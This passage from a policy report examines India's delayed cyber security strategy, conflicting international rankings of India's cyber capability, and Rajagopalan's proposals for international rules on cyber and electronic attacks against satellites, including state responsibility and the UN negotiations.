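The government had still not released the strategy by September 2025. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide by Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026), calls it the National Cyber Security Strategy 2020 and describes it as "under development". There was no sign of its release by November 2026, more than seven years after the task force began work.

Bhattacharjee (2022), in *India's delayed cyber security policy*, argues that the delay matters because without an up-to-date policy the government reacts to each incident separately. He calls the 2013 policy outdated and poorly implemented, and thinks foreign partners may expect a clear Indian policy before they cooperate more closely. The government has still done a good deal without a new strategy. It has imposed the six-hour reporting rule, issued security rules for telecom companies and, in 2024, released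 a reference framework that suggests critical sectors use only Indian products. It has also passed a data protection law, after critics lamented the lack of one following the AIIMS attack. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that the law and its 2025 rules emphasise prompt notification of breaches.

A published strategy would still help in ways that separate rules cannot, such as by setting priorities between sectors and giving Parliament a standard for judging spending. Instead, the government is preparing more partial plans. Free Press Journal's *India Plans National Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus* describes one with more than 50 recommendations for banks and other financial institutions. It would set common standards for reporting incidents and clarify responsibilities, issues that hospitals and power companies also face.

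### Third tier or top tier?

Two assessments of India seem to contradict each other. In 2021 IISS placed India in the lowest of its three tiers of cyber powers. In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, placed India in the top tier of its Global Cybersecurity Index.

They measure different things. IISS judged what fifteen states could achieve in cyberspace, including intelligence gathering, offensive operations and international influence as well as defence. Its third tier is for countries with strengths in some areas and serious weaknesses in others. IISS thought that India's offensive capability was effective in its region but focused on Pakistan, and that private companies had done more than the government to improve security. It thought India's best route to the second tier was to use its large digital industry and involve the whole of society in cyber security.

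The ITU checks whether a country has adopted legal, technical, organisational, training and cooperation measures, and relies heavily on what governments report. A country can therefore score well by having a law, a response team and a training programme, even if its hospitals still run old software. The year before the AIIMS attack, India had climbed from 47th to 10th in an earlier edition of the ITU's index, according to *Defence Cyber Command* (Katoch, 2021). In 2024 the ITU rated India favourably but identified organisational measures as the area where it had most room to improve.

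A third index, the Estonian-run National Cyber Security Index (2025), is harsher. It ranked India 52nd and gave it 0 out of 15 points for cyber security policy. It also gave India zero for high-level leadership, which seems too severe for a country with a national coordinator. The index accepts only certain public documents as evidence, so the score may partly reflect how little India publishes. The IISS judgement is the most relevant of the three to war between states, but it is also the oldest and predates the 2024 reforms.

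### What has changed since

The military now has some of the guidance it lacked. D. S. Hooda, a retired general whom Patil cites, had said that one of the Defence Cyber Agency's first tasks should be to produce a doctrine for using cyber capabilities in conventional operations. The joint doctrine of 2024 partly meets this need, and Bharadwaj expects the agency to put it into practice. The agency also ran a national exercise in 2025 and had earlier simulated attacks on its own network for practice.

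Civilian bodies are practising more too. ANI's *India Steps Up Cyber Defence Against AI-Enabled Threats* (2026) reports that CERT-In held ten exercises in June and July 2026 for 1,470 people from 345 organisations in sectors such as power, health care and space. In October Modi opened a cyber security training institute in Bhubaneswar for the central bank and, according to Hindustan Times' *Wars no longer fought with weapons alone* (2026), spoke of the need for a skilled workforce. The institute responds directly to the shortage of skilled workers that Rajagopalan described, though one institute will not end it. IANS's *Should allocate 15 pc of IT budget to cybersecurity* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, wants at least 15 per cent of government IT budgets to go on cyber security, but this is still only a proposal.

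It is hard to tell whether any of this has made India safer. Official counts of incidents rose from 1.15 million in 2023 to about 2.4 million in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026). More attacks could explain the increase, but so could better detection and reporting. The counts are also inconsistent, since Bharadwaj gives 1.5 million for 2023.

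India may add another body to the many that already handle cyber security. Aryan (2026) reports in *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* that the government is considering a civilian command centre under the IT ministry to deal with cyber attacks that use advanced AI models. Officials believe that such models will sharply reduce the time available to respond. The centre would coordinate central and state agencies, a role similar to that of the National Security Council Secretariat. A new AI law would give it powers.

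The armed forces still have no cyber command of their own. In 2021 the press reported plans for a "proper" cyber command in Madhya Pradesh, but CENJOWS (2026), a military think tank, published an article criticising India's continued reliance on the Defence Cyber Agency and calling for a unified structure. The government's current priority is a wider reform that would put army, navy and air force units under joint theatre commands. General N. S. Raja Subramani, the chief of defence staff, called these an operational necessity in November 2026, according to Webindia123's *Theatre Commands are operational imperative, not administrative requirement* (2026). A month earlier, Rediff's *Theatre Commands* (2026) had reported that the plan still needed approval from the cabinet's security committee, which chose agencies over commands in 2018.

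## What rules for states in cyberspace does Rajagopalan propose?

Rajagopalan's fullest proposals are in her 2019 UNIDIR paper on cyber and electronic attacks against space systems. She has not drafted a general code for cyberspace, and most of her later writing on rules also concerns outer space. Several of her ideas could apply to a power grid or a bank, although she does not work out how. *Is There A Space Skeleton Key for Unlocking Accountability in Cyberspace?* (Stimson Center, 2024) argues more generally that limits on the military use of space can inform the search for accountability in cyberspace. The governments of China and Russia, which both favour binding treaties on space, supported the UNIDIR project, but the views in the paper are Rajagopalan's own and she does not side with either government.

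### Gaps in the existing law

Rajagopalan examines the Outer Space Treaty, the UN Charter, the international radio regulations and export controls, and concludes that none properly deals with attacks that use no physical force.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires a state to hold consultations before any space activity that it expects to interfere harmfully with another country's peaceful activities. No state had used this procedure by 2019. Rajagopalan reads the article as prohibiting harmful interference, but the passage she quotes requires only consultation, and a government planning a covert attack is very unlikely to disclose it in advance. The treaty also bans placing weapons of mass destruction in space, but not other weapons. States disagree about whether "peaceful" uses must be non-military or merely non-aggressive. The looser reading could allow cyber and electronic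 weapons, and Rajagopalan worries that states will adopt it for fear that their rivals already have.

The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force and permits self-defence against an armed attack. A General Assembly resolution of 1974 defines aggression as the use of armed force by one state against another, but lets the Security Council add to its examples. Rajagopalan shows that these rules fit cyber operations badly. They leave unclear whether probing an adversary's defences counts as an attack, whether an attack on a private company is an attack on a state, how much proof a victim needs before responding, and what response would be proportionate.

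The International Telecommunication Union's radio regulations are a binding treaty with procedures for dealing with harmful interference, so they are relevant to jamming. But they do not distinguish deliberate interference from accidents, and they exempt military radio installations. Export controls worked better when two or three powers dominated space. Satellite technology now has many suppliers, and buyers can usually point to a civilian use for it, while the spread of hacking skills across borders is even harder to control.

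By 2023, in *A Consequence-based Approach Is Needed for Space Security*, Rajagopalan was calling the existing space regimes "futile" against current threats. This seems too strong. According to a Carnegie Endowment summary, one speaker regards the Outer Space Treaty as something like a constitution, whose principles still apply and which states can supplement with non-binding norms. But a principle such as due regard for other countries' activities does not establish how a victim may respond to a hack, which is the gap that concerns Rajagopalan.

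### When norms hold and when they break

Norms are non-binding expectations of how states should behave, and in space they have covered some of what the treaties do not. For decades states mostly refrained from testing anti-satellite weapons and from interfering with each other's satellites. According to the UNIDIR paper, norms work when states are committed to them and break down when states think they get in the way of keeping an advantage. Rajagopalan blames rivalry and cheap cyber tools for weakening norms, and also blames newcomers, since norms are likely to suffer when many of them enter a field.

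The point about newcomers is the weaker one. Rajagopalan (2021) notes in a commentary on the rules-based order that China broke the norm against anti-satellite tests in 2007 and India followed in 2019, but both had well-established space programmes by then. The wish for an advantage explains these cases better.

Rajagopalan (2021), in *Geopolitical Risks and Implications for International Peace and Security*, her notes for a UN webinar, argues that states have avoided using anti-satellite missiles partly because they fear others would do the same. She doubts that this fear restrains their use of less damaging methods. Deterrence also encourages secrecy, which makes rivals more insecure.

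### What should count as an armed attack?

Rajagopalan would start building new rules with a simple working definition of an armed attack in space. States would have to decide whether hacking, jamming or spoofing a satellite can count as one, and at what point a victim may use force. She expects most states to agree that an attack counts if it destroys equipment or kills people, but she doesn't expect the same agreement about tampering with data or stealing it. At the least, she wants states to agree on which acts are clearly prohibited and which could justify war.

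Rajagopalan recommends judging an attack by its scale and effects, regardless of the means used. She says this is already the dominant legal opinion but concedes that it may not be entirely satisfactory. One attraction of this approach is that a satellite that has lost its fuel to a hacker is as useless as one hit by a missile, even though only the missile creates debris.

The 2023 column develops this into a consequence-based approach. Rajagopalan would decide how strongly a victim state may respond by what it has lost, such as data or contact with a satellite. Many proposals for space would instead restrict capabilities, which is difficult because almost any satellite can do harm. The European Union and Japan prefer to regulate behaviour, and Japan's disarmament ambassador, Ogasawara Ichiro, argued in March 2023 that behaviour is easier to observe. That is true of a satellite that moves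 close to another, but much less so of an intrusion into a computer.

The column does not make clear whether likely or actual consequences matter. Rajagopalan writes that the approach would prohibit actions because of their likely consequences, which must be predicted, but a response based on the harm done can be decided only afterwards. The difference matters for intrusions that have not yet harmed anyone.

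The approach also does little about attribution. Rajagopalan suggests that demonstrating the loss can help establish a case against the perpetrator. The loss can show that the case is serious, but several different attackers, or an accident, could have caused it. In her UN notes, she warns that at a tense moment governments can and will treat faulty equipment as a deliberate attack. A rule based on effects alone would increase this danger. She says that any agreement should rest on evidence as well as consequences, but does not say how much evidence would be enough.

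Another obstacle is that states want to keep their cyber options. The UNIDIR paper acknowledges that some governments reluctant to use missiles will still want to be able to hack, and allows for separate agreements on the two. An effects test may be easier for them to accept because it bans no particular tool, but part of its appeal would be that it leaves them free to act below the threshold. Rajagopalan asks whether only the most egregious acts should be illegitimate, and leaves the question open.

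### Making states answer for attacks from their territory

Rajagopalan's proposal on state responsibility could cover some of what falls below that threshold. She models it on Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges states to prevent private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Her proposal would similarly make states responsible for preventing cyber and electronic attacks from within their borders, so a government could no longer escape blame by saying the hackers were private citizens.

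This would ease the attribution problem, because the victim would need to show where an attack came from but not who ordered it. Some of the problem would remain because hackers can work through third countries. The intruders who reached two American satellites, for example, went through Norway, and it would not be sensible to hold Norway responsible. A workable rule would have to hold a government responsible only if it knew of the attack, or should have known, and failed to do what it reasonably could to stop it.

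Rajagopalan's rule would also bind India. *Interpreting India's Cyber Statecraft* (Devanny and Laudrain, 2025) describes reports that a group called the Indian Cyber Force claimed minor attacks on Canadian government targets in 2023, during a diplomatic dispute. Nobody has publicly established a link between the group and the Indian government, but the rule would require India to act against the group even without one. India might resent this obligation but still comply. In *The Quest for Outer Space Norms*, published under her name by AsiaGlobal Online, Rajagopalan (2021) recalls that India objected to how the Security Council had "legislated" on weapons of mass destruction in 2004, yet passed a law to comply a year later.

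States have already accepted part of this proposal in a weaker form. According to a draft by a later UN working group, the OEWG (2020), a 2015 UN expert report recommended 11 norms of responsible state behaviour and reaffirmed that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and they should not damage critical infrastructure. The UNIDIR paper does not discuss the norms. The suspected Chinese intrusions into India's power grid came several years after the 2015 report, and Rajagopalan's account of why norms break down fits them well, since access to a rival's grid is an advantage. The norm against damaging infrastructure also leaves a gap, because an intruder who leaves malware dormant has not damaged anything.

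A resolution like 1540 would turn the expectation into a legal duty. But any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto it, and they include China, Russia and the United States, which all have reasons to protect their own cyber operations.

### Who would judge?

Rajagopalan also wants a neutral party to hear complaints about cyber and electronic attacks. She suggests this could be an agency with a UN mandate, which would have international legitimacy. She does not say who would sit on it or how it would obtain evidence. Intelligence services often hold the best evidence and will not want to share it, and the accused government may refuse to cooperate. Such an agency would still be useful in a crisis if it could establish whether a satellite had failed because of a hack or a fault, even without naming the hacker.

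Rajagopalan would start the discussions in the UN Disarmament Commission. The commission could define an armed attack on a space object, consider what verification an agreement would need, and list the technical means of verification states already have. The results would then go to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and to the Security Council.

### Applying the test to three cases

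The following comparison is this report's, not Rajagopalan's. Suppose hackers disable a satellite by burning up its fuel, leave malware dormant in a power grid, and steal hundreds of millions of identity records.

The effects test works best for the satellite because governments would have a definite loss to assess. The loss is permanent, its cost is measurable, and its effects may reach well beyond the target country. According to Raju and Saalman, the wartime attack on satellite ground terminals had effects across Europe. The test would not automatically make the loss an armed attack. Losing a television satellite is less dangerous than losing one that warns of incoming missiles, and Rajagopalan writes in her UN notes that the choice of target matters too.

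The dormant malware has had no effect yet. A test of likely consequences might cover it, but only if the victim could show that the intruders intended sabotage, not just spying. The rule on state responsibility is more promising, because the victim could demand that the government concerned stop the intruders without first proving what they wanted. For this to work, the rule would have to cover intrusions as well as attacks.

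The theft of records is enormous in scale, but it kills nobody and stops no machines, so the effects test probably does not cover it. The state where the thieves live would then have to investigate and prosecute them. The UN convention on cyber crime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 according to E-International Relations' *Cyber Diplomacy and the Rise of the “Global South”*, suits such a case better than rules on armed attack do. If a foreign intelligence service took the records, however, its own government is unlikely to prosecute it, and neither of Rajagopalan's rules helps much.

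Hackers are suspected of gaining access to India's power grid in preparation for a possible attack, and they appear to have stolen identity data on a mass scale, but none are publicly known to have destroyed an Indian satellite. India would therefore depend more on the rule about state responsibility than on the effects test.

### Treaties or voluntary measures?

Governments also disagree about whether new rules for space should be binding. China and Russia lead a group that insists on legal measures, while a group led by the United States prefers transparency and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as sharing information to lower the risk of misunderstanding. This dispute helped prevent agreement in the UN expert group that Rajagopalan advised in 2018 and 2019. A UN working group on responsible behaviour in space also ended without consensus in September 2023. In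 *Defining ‘Responsible Behavior’ in Space Is a Growing Necessity*, Rajagopalan blames Russia for wrecking it almost single-handedly, with support from China, Iran and Venezuela.

Russia's objection is stronger than Rajagopalan allows. In 2022 its delegate Konstantin Vorontsov asked who would decide how responsible a state was, and by what criteria. She replies that the purpose of the talks is to write down the criteria, but that doesn't settle who would decide. The neutral agency in the UNIDIR paper might be an answer, but she does not mention it in her reply.

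Rajagopalan regards treaties as the ideal but does not want states to wait for them. In the AsiaGlobal Online article, she argues that states will not invest in binding rules and verification until they have some confidence in each other. She recommends reaffirming the old norms through national pledges or regional agreements, while starting talks on the definitions and verification that a treaty would need. As a compromise, she also suggests making some confidence-building measures legally binding. States might, for example, accept a duty to share information about their space programmes without giving up any weapons. This could satisfy both camps or neither, since China and Russia want legal limits on weapons and some other states doubt that an effective treaty is possible now.

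By late 2023 she wanted states to build political confidence before insisting on legal measures. This is sensible, but the working group that had just failed was discussing voluntary norms, so the lack of trust evidently blocks those as well.

One way around the deadlock is to negotiate in several forums. *The Sixth Warfighting Domain* (Tepper et al., 2024) recommends using different forums to negotiate a series of non-binding agreements on space and cyber security. An April 2024 column in The Diplomat similarly stresses partnerships between like-minded countries to make rules and develop technical defences. The risk is that competing forums will produce conflicting rules. In 2023 Britain proposed a new UN group on norms for space and Russia proposed one on a treaty, and the Stockholm institute SIPRI reports that some delegations feared further polarisation.

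Rajagopalan also wants emerging space powers to have more say. She has proposed a UN expert group on space security, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with members from both developed and developing space powers. Her 2023 essay "Space and Cyber Global Governance: A View from the Global South" appeared in a series of 17 essays on cybersecurity and outer space from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, according to SpaceQ.

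### India and the UN talks

India's government accepts that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace. Arvind Gupta, then deputy national security adviser, said so in 2016, but added that the debate was "inconclusive" on whether a state could justify intervening in another country's networks. Rajagopalan wants states to settle such questions, at least for satellites, though leaving them open gives India more freedom to act.

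Devanny and Laudrain write that India also emphasises sovereignty and non-interference. They find that senior officials disagree about whether binding limits on cyber operations are desirable. Asoke Mukerji, a former ambassador who helped coordinate India's cyber diplomacy, has called for a more binding agreement, but few others have. India has stayed out of Western-led efforts to agree on the responsible use of commercial spyware.

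India successfully pushed for an open-ended UN working group on cyber security, arguing that it would be more representative than the small expert groups. Rajagopalan's own preference is similar. But CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the government's stance in the UN cyber talks passive. India is much more active at the World Trade Organization, where agreements are binding and so Indian interest groups try to shape India's position. If this explanation is right, India may pay least attention to the kind of voluntary norms Rajagopalan would begin with.

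The most recent working group on cyber security held its last session in July 2025. Its final report described the norms as voluntary and non-binding, according to IISD, which follows UN negotiations. The report also outlined a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. In March 2026 member states chose Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as its first chair, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. The Mechanism has one group for security problems and another for helping countries improve their defences. It reports to the First Committee, where Rajagopalan had wanted to send proposals on attacks in space.

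The dispute over binding rules resumed at the Mechanism's first full session in July 2026. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by the Russian association NAMIB. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that the European Union wanted states to begin carrying out their existing confidence-building measures.

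Rajagopalan is not known to have commented on the Mechanism. It could be a good place to negotiate her definitions and her rule on state responsibility, since it is permanent and open to all UN members. It is less suited to hearing complaints. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security advances work, shifts focus to implementation* says that many delegations want to keep making decisions by consensus, which would allow a government accused of an intrusion to block any finding against itself.
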